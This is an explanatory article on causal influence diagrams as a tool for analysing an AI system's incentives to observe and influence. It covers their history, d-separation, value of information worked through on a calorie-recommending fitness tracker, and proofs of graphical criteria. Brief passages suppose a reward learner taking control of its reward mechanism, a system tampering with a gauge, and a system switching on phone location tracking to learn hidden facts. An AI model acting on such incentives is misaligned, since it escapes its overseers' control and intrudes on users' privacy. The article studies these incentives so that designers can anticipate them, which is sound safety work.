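# Influence diagrams as a tool for reading an agent's incentives to observe and to influence

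## What is an influence diagram, and how does it picture an agent?

An influence diagram is a graph of a decision problem. Its nodes stand for someone's choices, the circumstances around them, and what the chooser is trying to maximise, and its arrows show how these bear on one another. Decision analysts, who advise organisations on choices under uncertainty, developed influence diagrams in the 1970s to help people choose well. Since 2019, AI safety researchers have used them to study systems built or trained to maximise an objective. They draw a system's situation as an influence diagram and work out from the arrows alone which facts the system would gain from observing and which parts of the world it would gain from influencing. These potential gains are the system's incentives, which a designer has good reason to know in advance. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) give two examples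 in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*: a classifier that sorts job applications should not use a candidate's ethnicity, and a system that learns from reward should not take control of the mechanism that delivers the reward.

### From decision aid to prediction

Analysts used the first influence diagrams in 1973 to model political conflicts in the Persian Gulf and to put a value on information that the US Defense Intelligence Agency collected, according to *Comment on Influence Diagram Retrospective*, a later note in the journal *Decision Analysis*. The conventional tool, the decision tree, has a separate branch for every sequence of choices and events, and the region had too many possible scenarios to fit in one. In *Software Development for Decision Analysis*, a report to DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, Miller (1974) described a way around this problem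 that a group at the Stanford Research Institute was studying. In this method, which the group called coalescence, an analyst looks at which uncertain quantities depend on which and removes the parts of the tree that only repeat one another. Miller's report cites an internal memorandum from October 1974 titled "Coalescence and Influence Diagrams".

Shachter, in *Model Building with Belief Networks and Influence Diagrams*, credits the first full description of influence diagrams to a 1976 report by Miller, Merkhofer, Howard, Matheson and Rice, and to a paper by Howard and Matheson. That paper, *Influence Diagrams* (Howard and Matheson, 2005), circulated as a technical report from 1981 but reached an archival journal only in 2005 (Horvitz, 2005, *From the Guest Editor*). It presents the diagram as a description formal enough for a computer and plain enough for people without technical training.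 Computer scientists were slower to adopt it, which Pearl (2005), in *Influence Diagrams—Historical and Personal Perspectives*, attributes to missing formal foundations. Researchers in automated reasoning turned instead to Bayesian networks, which are graphs of uncertain variables without decisions or utilities.

In all of this early work, the analyst was helping the decision-maker. In 2019, Everitt and colleagues instead used the diagram to examine a machine decision-maker from the outside, asking what it would have an incentive to observe and influence. A follow-up paper, *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021), describes this as inverting the traditional perspective.

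Both uses continue today. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses influence diagrams in the newer way, to state precisely the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows. In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025), which is closer to the original idea, a language-model agent draws an influence diagram of its task before it acts, consults it while acting, and revises it as it learns more.

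### The fitness tracker

The running example in the 2019 paper is a machine-learning system that recommends how many calories a person should eat. Its objective is the person's fitness. The best intake depends on how physically active the person is, but the system can't measure activity directly and has only a step count from a fitness tracker. The influence diagram for this example has four nodes.

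| Variable | Kind of node | Arrows into it come from |
|---|---|---|
| Physical activity | Chance | nothing in the diagram |
| Step count | Chance | Physical activity |
| Calorie intake | Decision | Step count |
| Fitness | Utility | Physical activity and calorie intake |

A *chance node* is a variable that the agent does not set and that is not the objective. (The 2021 paper calls these structure nodes.) A *decision node*, usually drawn as a rectangle, is a variable whose value the agent chooses. A *utility node*, usually an octagon or a diamond, is a number that the agent tries to make large. If a diagram has several utility nodes, the agent maximises their sum.

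Unlike the other arrows, an arrow into a decision is an *information link*, which shows what is known when the decision is made. The arrow from step count to calorie intake means that the system knows the step count when it makes its recommendation. Physical activity has no such arrow because it is hidden from the system. Shachter warns that an information link does not mean the decision depends on the variable. Someone choosing a holiday activity may see the weather forecast and then do what they would have done anyway. The link shows that the forecast is available, but not whether a good decision-maker would use it.

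The arrows may never form a loop. This rules out an information link from fitness to calorie intake, because fitness depends partly on the intake and the system cannot observe the result of a choice before making it. A diagram can still show feedback over time if each variable has a separate node for each moment. Prices and quantities affect each other, for example, but today's price affects tomorrow's quantity, which affects the price the day after.

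The rectangle makes the diagram a picture of an agent. It stands for a decision, which is chosen to maximize expected utility, while everything else in the diagram follows fixed probabilities. Everitt and colleagues connect this with Daniel Dennett's distinction between a physical stance, which explains a thing by its mechanics, and an intentional stance, which explains it by its goals. An influence diagram suits the intentional stance, while a graph with only chance nodes suits the physical one. The same event can be a decision node or a chance node, depending on whose decision the diagram models. In Shachter's example of a medical screening test, the treatment is a decision node for the patient, who will choose it. It is a chance node for the health provider deciding whether to offer the test, because the provider is uncertain what the patient will choose.

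### Graph, probabilities and policy

So far the diagram gives only the structure of the problem, without numbers. Everitt and colleagues strictly distinguish this *graph* from the *model*, which is the graph together with its probabilities. To get a model, an analyst lists the possible values of every variable and then specifies, for each chance and utility node, how likely each value is given the values of the node's parents (the nodes with arrows into it). For the tracker, this means stating how common different activity levels are, how the step count varies at each level, and what fitness results from each pairing of activity and intake.

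The decision node has no probabilities until the agent supplies them by choosing a *policy*, which is a rule for what the agent does given each possible observation. If the step count can be low or high and the recommendation can be small or large, the system has four policies without randomness. It can always recommend a small intake, always recommend a large one, recommend more to people with high counts, or recommend more to people with low counts. A policy may also randomise. If the designer deletes the information link, only the first two of these four policies remain.

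Once a policy is in place, every combination of events has a definite probability. Write $a$ for activity, $s$ for step count, $c$ for calorie intake, $f$ for fitness and $\pi$ for the policy. Then

$$P(a,s,c,f \mid \pi) = P(a)\,P(s\mid a)\,\pi(c\mid s)\,P(f\mid a,c).$$

There is one factor per node, and each factor mentions only that node and its parents. The *expected utility* of the policy is the average fitness under these probabilities,

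$$V^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}[\,f \mid \pi\,],$$

and an *optimal policy* is one with the highest expected utility. Which of the tracker's policies is optimal depends on the numbers, and the next section supplies some.

The analysis of incentives assumes that the agent follows an optimal policy. Everitt and colleagues concede that perfect rationality is almost always an unrealistic assumption. They defend it on the grounds that systems approach perfect rationality as they become more intelligent, so the assumption gives a clue to what a system is striving towards even when it falls short.

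It may seem that the graph, with the numbers stripped out, says very little. In fact its commitments are strong, and they lie in the arrows that are missing. An arrow means only that one variable may affect another. A missing arrow is a flat denial. The tracker diagram has no arrow from step count to fitness, so it commits its author to the view that the count has no effect on fitness except by way of the recommendation. (Someone who walks further because the number on their wrist is disappointing would be a counterexample, and the diagram would need another arrow.)

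Shachter describes a case where a structural mistake of this sort was expensive. For many years the accepted model of bidding for contracts contained a hidden assumption that once a company knows its own bid, its rivals' bids give it no further information about what the contract is worth. But the worth of the contract influences everybody's bid, so a company that wins has learned that its rivals valued the contract less than it did, and that its own estimate was probably too high. Oil companies paid many extra millions of dollars for leases on the Gulf Coast before Capen, Clapp and Campbell found the error in 1971. Nobody had noticed it in the mathematics, but it would have been much easier to spot as a missing arrow in an influence diagram.

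### Why the arrows must be causal

A graph can correctly describe which variables carry information about which and still be wrong about what would happen if someone changed one of them. Shachter's example is a vehicle whose mission requires a full fuel tank. In one graph, arrows run from the tank to the gauge and from the tank to the mission. In another, arrows run from the gauge to the tank and from the tank to the mission. Any set of probabilities that fits one graph also fits the other, so the two are equivalent for someone who only observes. But the second graph implies that pushing the gauge's needle to "full" would fill the tank and help the mission. Only the first is a *causal* graph, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first can change the second.

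This matters for incentives because what an agent would gain by influencing something depends on what would happen if it interfered. A diagram with the wrong arrows would make it seem that a machine with this mission has a reason to tamper with the gauge.

An *intervention* sets a variable from outside and overrides whatever normally determines it, while every other relationship in the model stays the same. On the graph, it cuts the arrows into the variable and leaves the arrows out of it. Suppose someone shakes the fitness tracker until it reads 10,000 steps. The arrow from physical activity to step count no longer operates. The recommendation may well change, and the person's fitness may change as a result, but the shaking has not made the person more active. Researchers write this intervention as $do(\text{step count} = 10{,}000)$. A *soft intervention* changes how a variable responds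 to its parents and need not fix its value. For example, better tracker firmware could make the step count follow activity more closely.

The difference between seeing and doing can be large. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, illustrates it with a garden sprinkler that is on half of the time. When it is on, the grass is healthy with probability 0.9; when it is off, with probability 0.1. A visitor who sees healthy grass can conclude that the sprinkler is on with probability 0.9. A gardener who lays healthy turf learns nothing at all about the sprinkler, and the probability that it is on stays at 0.5:

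$$P(\text{on}\mid\text{healthy}) = 0.9, \qquad P(\text{on}\mid do(\text{healthy})) = 0.5.$$

Ordinary influence diagrams already have some causal content, because anything downstream of a decision is an effect of it. Everitt and colleagues define a *causal influence diagram* as one in which every arrow between variables is causal, including those far from any decision. This lets an analyst ask about interventions on any chance or utility node. A later section discusses the dispute over how much causal knowledge this requires.

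Some questions about agents are counterfactual, and probabilities for each intervention do not settle them. One example is whether the system would have given *this* person a different recommendation if they had been more active, with everything else about the case unchanged. A version of Carey's sprinkler example with two gardens shows why. In the first garden, 90% of lawns thrive only with water and the other 10% only without it. In the second, 80% thrive only with water, 10% thrive regardless and 10% never thrive. In both gardens, the probability of healthy grass is 0.9 with the sprinkler on and 0.1 with it off, so no experiment with the sprinkler and a fresh lawn could tell the gardens apart.

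If we see that a lawn is healthy but don't see whether the sprinkler is on, we can ask how likely it is that the lawn would be healthy had the sprinkler been on. In the first garden, water ruins one in ten of the healthy lawns, so the probability is 0.9. In the second garden, there are no lawns that water ruins, so the probability is 1.

To answer such questions, the 2021 paper by Everitt and colleagues uses a *structural causal influence model*, an idea that goes back to the statistician Philip Dawid. Each chance or utility variable is an exact function of its parents and of one private random input that stands for everything the diagram leaves out. The step count, for example, might be a function of physical activity and of how loosely the strap sits. The decision has no function until the agent picks a policy, which then serves as its function. To compute a counterfactual, the analyst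 uses what actually happened to work out what the random inputs probably were, makes the intervention, and runs the functions again with those inputs held fixed. The definitions of some incentives in later sections compare an actual case with a counterfactual one in this way, so they make sense only in a structural model.

### Reading independence off the graph

Whether an agent gains from learning a fact depends largely on whether the fact gives it new information about something it cares about. This can be calculated from a full set of probabilities, but a method called *d-separation* often settles it from the graph alone. The analyst picks two variables, notes which others are already known, and traces every path between the two, following arrows in either direction. Each path is either open or closed. If all of them are closed, the two variables are d-separated, and learning one gives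 no further information about the other, given what is already known. Three patterns determine whether a path is open.

The first is the **chain**, in which the arrows run straight through the middle variable. Shachter's example is the value of a stock yesterday, today and tomorrow, assuming that yesterday's value affects tomorrow's only through today's. Yesterday's value can then help someone predict tomorrow's only if they don't know today's. In general, a chain is open until the middle variable is known, and then it closes.

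In a **fork**, the middle variable is a common cause of the other two. For example, when patients receive the same experimental drug, each recovery is evidence about how good the drug is and therefore about the next patient's chances. If the drug's effectiveness were already known exactly, earlier recoveries would not change our estimate of those chances. So a fork, too, is open until the middle variable is known.

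A **collider** works the other way round. Two arrows meet at the middle variable, which is a common effect, and the path is closed until an observer learns that effect or anything downstream of it. For example, a guest may be coming down with a cold and may also be allergic to the host's cat. The two are unrelated, but once we see the guest sneeze, they become rival explanations, and evidence against one counts in favour of the other.

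A longer path is open only if every segment along it is open. Shachter extends the sneezing story in a way that uses all three patterns. The guest notices scratches on the furniture. The path from cold to scratches runs

cold → sneezing ← cat allergy ← cat → scratched furniture.

The path from the scratched furniture to the cold has a fork at the cat, a chain at the allergy and a collider at the sneezing. Before the guest sneezes, the collider keeps the path closed, and the scratches have no bearing on whether the guest has a cold. Once the guest has sneezed, the path is open, and the scratches make a cold less likely because they point to a cat. If the guest then sees the cat, the fork closes, and the scratches are irrelevant again.

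The same procedure works on the fitness tracker, where two paths connect step count with fitness, a fork through physical activity and a chain through calorie intake. If the recommendation is already fixed, so that calorie intake is known, the chain is closed but the fork is still open, and the step count still carries information about fitness because it reflects activity. If physical activity is also known, the fork closes too, and the step count provides no further information about fitness, however accurate the tracker is.

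Verma and Pearl proved in 1988 that if two variables are d-separated given what is known, they are independent given what is known, under every set of probabilities that fits the graph. If a path is open, the variables can still be independent. Later work established only that at least one set of probabilities makes them dependent. In an example from Shachter, two fair coins determine a prize, so an arrow runs from each coin to the prize, and the player wins if the coins match. Someone who sees only the first coin still thinks the player has an even chance of winning, so that coin by itself is no evidence about the prize, even though it helps to determine it. Cases like this depend on exactly balanced probabilities, and Meek showed in 1995 that almost all probability assignments produce dependence wherever a path is open.

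### What a test on the graph can establish

Tests for incentives have the same lopsided character as d-separation. A graph without numbers cannot settle whether a particular system has an incentive to observe or influence something, because the answer may turn on the numbers. What it can settle is whether such an incentive is possible. A diagram *admits* an incentive if at least one assignment of probabilities and utilities to it produces that incentive. (The 2019 paper says "compatible with", and the 2021 paper says "admits".)

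The tracker diagram admits an incentive to observe the step count, because the count improves the recommendation under some choices of numbers. If the arrow from physical activity to fitness were removed, the diagram would no longer admit this incentive. Fitness would then depend on calorie intake alone, so whatever numbers were chosen, one level of intake would be best for everybody, and a system that always recommended that level would do as well as one that consulted the tracker.

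A *graphical criterion* is a rule for sorting diagrams into these two groups by looking only at the arrows. According to Carey, a good criterion should be both sound and complete. It is *sound* if it never rules out an incentive that the diagram admits, and *complete* if it rules out every incentive that the diagram does not admit. Either property is easy to achieve alone. A rule that never ruled anything out would be sound, and a rule that ruled out everything would be complete, but neither would be useful. A criterion with both properties rules out exactly the incentives that the diagram does not admit.

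If a sound test rules out an incentive to influence, say, a user's opinions, then an optimal system has no such incentive, whatever the true probabilities are, provided that the diagram is right. A failure to rule the incentive out is weaker evidence. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method can overestimate incentives, because a graph may permit an incentive that the actual numbers do not produce. They expect that something like Meek's result also holds for incentives, which would make such false alarms rare, but they do not prove it. If a complete test does not rule out an incentive, no further analysis of the same graph can, and the designer has to find out more about the probabilities or change the system so that it has a different diagram.

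## Which facts would the agent gain from observing?

To find out what a fact is worth to an agent, compare two versions of its decision problem. In one the agent knows the fact when it decides, in the other it does not, and everything else is the same. The difference between the best expected utilities in the two versions is the *value of information*, which Howard defined in 1966, some years before the first influence diagrams. On a diagram, the two versions differ by a single arrow. Write $V^*_{X\to D}$ for the expected utility of an optimal policy when there is an information link from the variable $X$ to the decision $D$, and $V^*_{X\not\to D}$ for the same quantity when there is no such link. Then

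$$\mathrm{VoI}(X) = V^*_{X\to D} - V^*_{X\not\to D}.$$

If the agent does not observe $X$, the analyst adds the link to calculate the first term. If it does, the analyst deletes the link to calculate the second. Neither change requires adjusting the probabilities, because they belong to the chance and utility nodes and the link runs into a decision. In their 2019 paper, Everitt and colleagues call a positive value an *observation incentive*. The value is never negative, because the agent can ignore a useless fact.

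$X$ can be any variable that is not a descendant of the decision, meaning that following the arrows forward from the decision never leads to it. A link from a descendant back to the decision would create a loop, so $X$ cannot be fitness in the tracker example, or the person's weight next month. Their weight this morning is a different variable, and we can ask what the system would gain from knowing it.

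Value of information also requires weaker assumptions about the diagram than the other incentives do. Everitt and colleagues note in their 2021 paper that the results about it hold even if some of the arrows are not causal. An extra observation changes what the agent knows but not how the world works, so the diagram only needs to give the right probabilities under each policy.

### The fitness tracker in numbers

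The 2019 paper extends the fitness-tracker example with a fifth variable, an estimate of walking distance. The tracker calculates this estimate from the step count alone, with some added noise. The system sees both the count and the estimate when it recommends a calorie intake. Everitt and colleagues discuss this case without numbers, but a few invented ones make it exact.

Suppose half of all people are highly active and half are not. The step count is either high or low, and it matches the person's true activity 80% of the time. The distance estimate is also either high or low, and it matches the step count 90% of the time. Fitness is 1 if the system recommends a large intake to an active person or a small intake to an inactive one, and 0 otherwise. Expected fitness is then the probability that the recommendation suits the person.

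With nothing to go on, the system is right half the time, whatever it recommends. If it sees the step count and follows it, it is right 80% of the time. If it sees only the distance estimate, it is right when the tracker made no error at either stage, and also when it made an error at both and the second cancelled the first:

$$0.8\times 0.9 + 0.2\times 0.1 = 0.74.$$

If the system sees both the count and the distance, the distance could change its guess only when the two disagree. Suppose the count is high and the distance is low. An active person produces this pair of readings with probability $0.8\times 0.1 = 0.08$, and an inactive person with probability $0.2\times 0.1 = 0.02$. The odds are four to one that the person is active, the same as with the count alone. The system should therefore follow the count and ignore the distance, and it is still right 80% of the time.

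| What the system observes | Best expected fitness |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 |
| Distance estimate only | 0.74 |
| Step count, with or without the distance estimate | 0.8 |
| Physical activity itself | 1 |

Each value of information is the difference between two rows. A system that has the step count and the distance estimate would gain $1 - 0.8 = 0.2$ from learning the person's true activity, but it gains nothing from the distance estimate.

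The value of observing the step count depends on the agent's other observations, which the definition holds fixed. If the system loses the count but keeps the distance estimate, expected fitness falls by 0.06, from 0.8 to 0.74. If the designer has already removed the distance estimate, losing the count lowers expected fitness by 0.3. This could easily mislead someone who tests a system by removing one input at a time. They might conclude from the 0.06 drop that the system barely used the step count, when its best policy may have used nothing else.

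Observing activity is also worth more to a system that observes less else. Its value is 0.2 to a system with the step count, 0.26 to one with only the distance estimate, and 0.5 to one with no observations. So in this example, if a designer removes a proxy for a fact, the system would gain more from observing the fact itself.

The distance estimate would remain useless even if it matched the step count perfectly. Processing a signal cannot add information about its source, a principle known as the data processing inequality. The estimate is useless to an agent that makes ideal use of the information it has, but a real learning system with little training data might well do better with a preprocessed input.

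### The test on the graph

All of these zero and positive values came from arithmetic, but the arrows alone are enough to show which facts could be worth something. According to the criterion of Everitt and colleagues, a diagram with one decision admits a positive value of information for $X$ exactly when $X$ is d-connected to a utility node downstream of $D$, given $D$ and the agent's other observations. (Two variables are d-connected when at least one path between them is open.) If $\mathrm{Pa}_D$ stands for the agent's observations and $U_D$ for the utility nodes downstream of the decision, the condition is

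$$X \not\perp U_D \;\mid\; \{D\}\cup \mathrm{Pa}_D\setminus\{X\}.$$

Utility nodes that the agent cannot influence give it no reason to observe anything. Suppose the calorie system's objective also included subscription revenue, which depends on the exchange rate but not on what the system recommends. A currency forecast would then help predict the total score, but it would not help the system choose anyone's calorie intake.

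The decision has to be among the known variables because otherwise every observation would look informative. An observation can influence the recommendation, which influences fitness, so the chain from the observation to fitness is open until the decision is fixed. In the tracker diagram without the arrow from activity to fitness, that chain is the only path from the step count to fitness, so the step count is worthless there.

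The known variables include the agent's other observations because a fact is worth learning only if it adds to what the agent already knows. $X$ itself must be left out, since observing it would add nothing if the agent already knew it.

Now take the distance estimate, with calorie intake and step count as the known variables. Three paths connect it to fitness:

- distance ← step count ← activity → fitness
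- distance → calorie intake → fitness
- distance → calorie intake ← step count ← activity → fitness

Knowing the step count closes the chain on the first path, and knowing the calorie intake does the same on the second. On the third path, calorie intake is a collider, so knowing it opens that part of the path, but knowing the step count closes the next part. Because no path is open, observing the distance estimate has no value to the agent, whatever numbers the model uses.

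When calorie intake and distance are known, the step count is still connected to fitness through their common cause, activity. Activity has a direct arrow to fitness, which conditioning on other variables cannot block. The diagram therefore allows observing either the step count or activity to have positive value, and the numbers above confirm that both do.

### Tracing the paths by hand

Listing every path is slow in a larger diagram. The 2019 paper offers a marking procedure that gives the same answer and that a person can carry out with a pencil:

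1. Check that $X$ is not a descendant of the decision. If it is, the question does not arise.
2. Mark the decision and all of the agent's observations except $X$.
3. Follow the arrows forward from the decision to a utility node.
4. From there, travel backwards, against the arrows, without passing through a marked node. At any unmarked node on the way, you may turn round and travel forwards.
5. While travelling forwards, pass only through unmarked nodes. On arriving at a marked node, turn round and travel backwards again, as in step 4.

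If a route reaches $X$, the diagram allows $X$ to have positive value of information. The analyst has to try each utility node that the decision can reach. The turning rules restate the three patterns of d-separation. A route can go straight on through an unmarked node in a chain, turn forwards at an unmarked fork, or turn back up the other arm of a collider if the node there is marked.

The last rule has surprising consequences. Suppose the diagram also shows the tracker's firmware version, with an arrow to the step count, and the system cannot see it. To test the firmware, we mark calorie intake, step count and distance. A path runs forward from calorie intake to fitness, then back to activity. Activity is unmarked, so the path can turn round there and go forward to the step count. The step count is marked, so the path can turn round again and go back up the other incoming arrow to the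 firmware.

So the system may gain from knowing the firmware version, even though the version has no bearing on how active anyone is. It would help the system to interpret the count. Say that four trackers in five have a good version, which is right 95% of the time, while the fifth has a bug that makes it right only 20% of the time. Overall the count is still right 80% of the time. A system that knew the version could do the opposite of what a buggy tracker suggested and be right 80% of the time in those cases too. Its expected fitness would be

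$$0.8\times 0.95 + 0.2\times 0.8 = 0.92,$$

so the firmware version is worth 0.12. If the system saw neither the count nor the distance estimate, there would be nothing to interpret. The route would have no marked node at which to turn back, and the version would be worth nothing.

The procedure derives from an algorithm in *Bayes-Ball* (Shachter, 2013), a paper that dates from a 1998 conference. Shachter imagines a ball travelling around the graph. An unobserved chance node lets the ball through, and also bounces it back towards the node's children if it came from one of them. An observed node blocks a ball that comes from a child and bounces back one that comes from a parent. The algorithm records the directions in which it has sent the ball from each node and never repeats one, so its running time grows only in proportion to the size of the graph.

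Unlike the 2019 test, Bayes-ball has a separate symbol for variables that are exact functions of their parents, such as body mass index, which is calculated from height and weight. If a diagram has an arrow from body mass index to fitness, and the agent already sees height and weight, the 2019 test would count the index as possibly worth observing, because an ordinary chance node may vary even when its parents are fixed. Shachter's rules would count it as irrelevant. A test's completeness is therefore relative to what the diagram can express, and an analyst who knows more than the arrows show can sometimes rule out more variables.

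### Observations an optimal agent can ignore

An observation is *requisite* if it passes the test, meaning that the graph alone does not show it to be useless for the decision. The step count is requisite, but the distance estimate is not. Deleting the information links from all non-requisite observations gives the *minimal reduction* of the diagram, which the 2019 paper calls the reduced graph. For the tracker, this removes only the arrow from distance to calorie intake, so the distance node and the arrow into it from the step count remain.

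Deleting these links was originally a way to save computation. With two observations that can each be high or low, the system might face four situations and has $2^4 = 16$ deterministic policies. After the deletion there are two situations and four policies, and at least one of the four is as good as the best of the sixteen. Carey points out that the saving is exponential. The minimal reduction is also useful for studying incentives. An influence that reaches the agent only through an observation it can ignore need not change what the agent does, so several of the tests in later sections begin by deleting links from such observations.

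Deleting all of these links at once is not obviously safe. Suppose a person wears two wristbands that each record activity perfectly. While the system has one band, the other is worth nothing. If the designer therefore removes both, expected fitness falls from 1 to 0.5.

The minimal reduction avoids this problem because it depends on the graph, not the numbers. Each band has an open path through activity to fitness, so both are requisite and both links stay. In their 2021 paper, Everitt and colleagues prove the general point with a property of d-separation. If each of two observations is d-separated from utility given the other, then the two together are d-separated from utility. Observations that are useless one at a time according to the graph are therefore useless as a group, and some optimal policy ignores all of them.

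### Why a complete test needed its own proof

The test is sound because d-separation is sound. If $X$ is d-separated from the downstream utilities, then for any given choice and values of the other observations, expected utility does not depend on $X$. A choice that is best for one value of $X$ is therefore best for all of them, so the agent loses nothing by ignoring $X$. The 2021 proof constructs a policy that ignores the useless observations by taking any optimal policy and replacing those inputs with fixed values.

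Completeness does not follow in the same way. If two variables are d-connected, some set of probabilities makes them dependent, so $X$ can carry information about utility, but that information may not be useful to the agent. An observation might change the spread of possible utilities while leaving the average the same, which makes no difference to an agent that maximises expected utility. Or it might change the average for every choice without changing which choice is best.

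The second possibility is ordinary. Suppose the distance estimate in the tracker example came instead from a satellite receiver, so that it depended directly on the person's activity and not on the step count. Suppose also that it were right 74% of the time, with errors independent of the step counter's. There would then be an open path from distance through activity to fitness, and the estimate would be informative. When it agreed with the step count, the probability that the count was right would rise to about 92%. When they disagreed, that probability would fall to about 58%, which is still more than half, so the system should follow the count in every case and the satellite estimate would be worth nothing. If the receiver were right 90% of the time, the system would do better to follow the receiver, and the estimate would be worth 0.1.

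A proof that the test is complete must give, for every diagram that passes, at least one set of probabilities and utilities under which the best decision depends on $X$. In the simplest such diagram, arrows run from $X$ to the decision and the utility, and from the decision to the utility. Van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*, let $X$ be a fair coin and set the utility to 1 if the decision matches the coin and 0 otherwise. An agent that sees the coin gets 1, while one that guesses gets 0.5 on average, so observing $X$ is worth 0.5.

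The general proof turns every other diagram into a version of this game. A diagram that passes the test must contain a path of forward arrows from the decision to some utility node, and an open path between $X$ and that node. If the open path has no colliders, its variables can all copy one coin flip, so that $X$ reveals what the decision has to match. A copied value cannot pass through a collider, where two arrows meet, because it would have to travel against an arrow. But such a path is open only if the agent observes the collider or something downstream of it, and the proof treats that observation as a scrambled message.

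A tracker with a privacy feature shows how this works. Before each report, the tracker flips a fair coin, which serves as a key. On heads it reports the person's true activity level, and on tails it reports the opposite. The path from the key to fitness is

key → report ← activity → fitness.

An agent that sees only the report is right half the time, because the report is as likely to be false as true. An agent that sees only the key is also right half the time. An agent that sees both can unscramble the report and is always right, so the key is worth 0.5 to an agent that sees the report and nothing to one that does not.

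For a path with several colliders, the 2019 proof repeats the trick. Label the starting points of the arrows along the path $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_l$, with $s_0$ at the end near $X$ and $s_l$ at the end near the utility. Each is $+1$ or $-1$ according to a separate fair coin flip, and $X$ copies $s_0$. Each collider is the product of the two values that meet there, so the observation $o_i = s_{i-1}s_i$ reveals whether two neighbouring signs agree and nothing more. The utility is the product of $s_l$ and the decision, which is 1 if they match and $-1$ if they do not. An agent that sees $X$ and all the colliders can multiply its observations together:

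$$x\cdot o_1\cdot o_2\cdots o_l = s_0\,(s_0 s_1)(s_1 s_2)\cdots(s_{l-1}s_l) = s_l.$$

Every sign except the last, $s_l$, appears twice and cancels, so the agent chooses $s_l$ and gets a utility of 1 every time. Without $X$, it knows where along the path the signs change but not the value of any sign. Reversing every sign would leave its observations unchanged, so $s_l$ is equally likely to be $+1$ or $-1$. No policy can then average more than 0, so observing $X$ raises the agent's expected utility by 1 in this model.

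Real systems are unlikely to have numbers like these. They show only that a rule based on the arrows alone would sometimes be wrong if it excluded $X$.

### Who proved what

In 1998, Fagiuoli and Zaffalon proposed a version of the test for diagrams with one utility node and one or more decisions, and proved it sound. In 2001, Lauritzen and Nilsson showed how to apply it repeatedly in diagrams with several decisions, deleting useless links until none are left. Most of this earlier work aimed to speed up the search for an optimal policy. Soundness is enough for that purpose because it guarantees that every deleted link is useless, and leaving a useless link in place only slows the search.

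*Welldefined Decision Scenarios*, a 1999 conference paper by Nielsen and Jensen (2013), contains an early attempt at completeness. They call a variable *required* for a decision if, under some set of numbers, the optimal choice depends on it, and give graphical rules meant to identify exactly these variables. In 2019, Everitt and colleagues credited them with a completeness proof but doubted that "required" always meant the same as "requisite". The published version of Everitt and colleagues' work, by a partly different group in 2021, was more critical and identified two faults.

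One fault is that Nielsen and Jensen's main rule tests whether $X$ is d-connected to a relevant utility given everything the agent has observed before the decision, including $X$ itself. Taken literally, the rule would classify the tracker's step count as useless, because someone who already knows the count learns nothing more from it. This looks like a slip, and leaving $X$ out of the observed variables fixes it.

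The other, more serious fault is that the argument infers that the decision depends on $X$ from the claim that utility does. The satellite receiver shows that this inference can fail. Nielsen and Jensen work through numerical examples in which the best choice depends on an observation, and they write that these examples make this half of their theorem apparent. But each example covers only one diagram, and the theorem needs a method that works for every diagram it covers.

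Everitt and colleagues therefore describe their own proof as the first correct one. They add that Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2020) and Lee and Bareinboim (2020) independently discovered the result after the 2019 preprint appeared. Van Merwijk and colleagues later proved completeness for many diagrams with several decisions, but not for every diagram in which an agent forgets what it once knew.

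### Reading the result

If the agent observes a variable, a positive result means that an optimal decision may depend on it. The designer should expect the system to use the variable unless the numbers make it useless, as with the weaker satellite receiver.

For a variable that the agent does not observe, the result is a warning that the agent would do better if it knew the variable and might find a way to learn it. Everitt and colleagues describe two ways. The agent may infer the variable, at least in part, from what it can see. The calorie system does this whenever it follows the step count, which matters only as evidence about activity. The agent may also find a way to observe the variable directly. Their examples are a poker player who sneaks a look at an opponent's cards and a company that orders an extra market analysis before making a decision.

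Read strictly, a diagram with no information link from the opponent's cards to the player's bet rules out the second route. But diagrams are usually approximations, so a missing link from a variable with a high value of information is worth checking again. The size of the value roughly indicates how strong the agent's incentive is to find a way to observe the variable. If the calorie system could measure activity directly, for example by switching on location tracking in a person's phone, it would gain from doing so as long as the drawbacks amounted to less than 0.2 units of fitness. To analyse that possibility properly, the designer would have to add the choice to switch on tracking to the diagram as a separate decision.

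A negative result is more conclusive, but it holds only for the observations in the diagram. The firmware version is worth 0.12 to a system that observes the step count, but nothing to one that doesn't. A designer who adds an input therefore needs to rerun the test on every other variable, including those it previously found to have no value.

A fact can also have no value of information because the agent already gets everything useful in it from other sources. Even if an agent would gain nothing from observing a sensitive attribute such as ethnicity, its decisions may still vary with that attribute through a proxy.

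## Which facts will the agent's decision depend on, and how can sensitive ones be kept out?

A pilot whose altimeter has broken beyond repair would benefit greatly from knowing the plane's altitude. Altitude therefore has a high value of information, but the pilot's next move cannot depend on it, because the pilot has no reading of it. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, use this case to argue that value of information overstates the incentives that shape what an agent does, because it measures the gain from an observation the agent may be unable to make. To predict an agent's decisions, or to keep a sensitive fact from affecting them, a designer needs to know which facts will affect the decisions given what the agent observes.

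The main example is a lecturer who wants students to do well in a test and must decide whether to put a lecture online. Knowing how many students will be ill would help, but the lecturer can't find that out in advance. The lecturer does know what the reviewers thought of a recent paper, but this has no bearing on the test. The number of graduate students in the class is both known and relevant, because it affects attendance, so it is the only one of these facts that a good decision might depend on.

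### Response incentives

A policy *responds* to a variable $X$ if setting $X$ from outside would change the decision in at least one case. In a structural causal influence model, a case is one setting $\varepsilon$ of all the private random inputs. If $D(\varepsilon)$ is the decision that the policy produces in that case and $D_x(\varepsilon)$ is the decision after the intervention $do(X=x)$, the policy responds to $X$ when

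$$D_x(\varepsilon) \neq D(\varepsilon)\quad\text{for some } x \text{ and } \varepsilon.$$

$X$ has a *response incentive* if every optimal policy responds to it. Requiring this of every optimal policy excludes arbitrary responses. For example, when two options are equally good, one optimal policy could choose between them by the day of the week, but another could ignore the day, so the day has no response incentive.

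A variable $X$ can have a response incentive even if the agent does not observe it. The calorie system from the previous section cannot observe the tracker's firmware version, but a buggy version changes the step count, which changes the recommendation. The firmware version therefore has a response incentive, and so does physical activity.

Everitt and colleagues prove in their 2021 paper that a diagram with one decision admits a response incentive on $X$ if and only if its minimal reduction contains a directed path from $X$ to the decision. The minimal reduction is the diagram without the links from observations that the graph shows to be useless, so any path that remains reaches the decision through an observation worth using.

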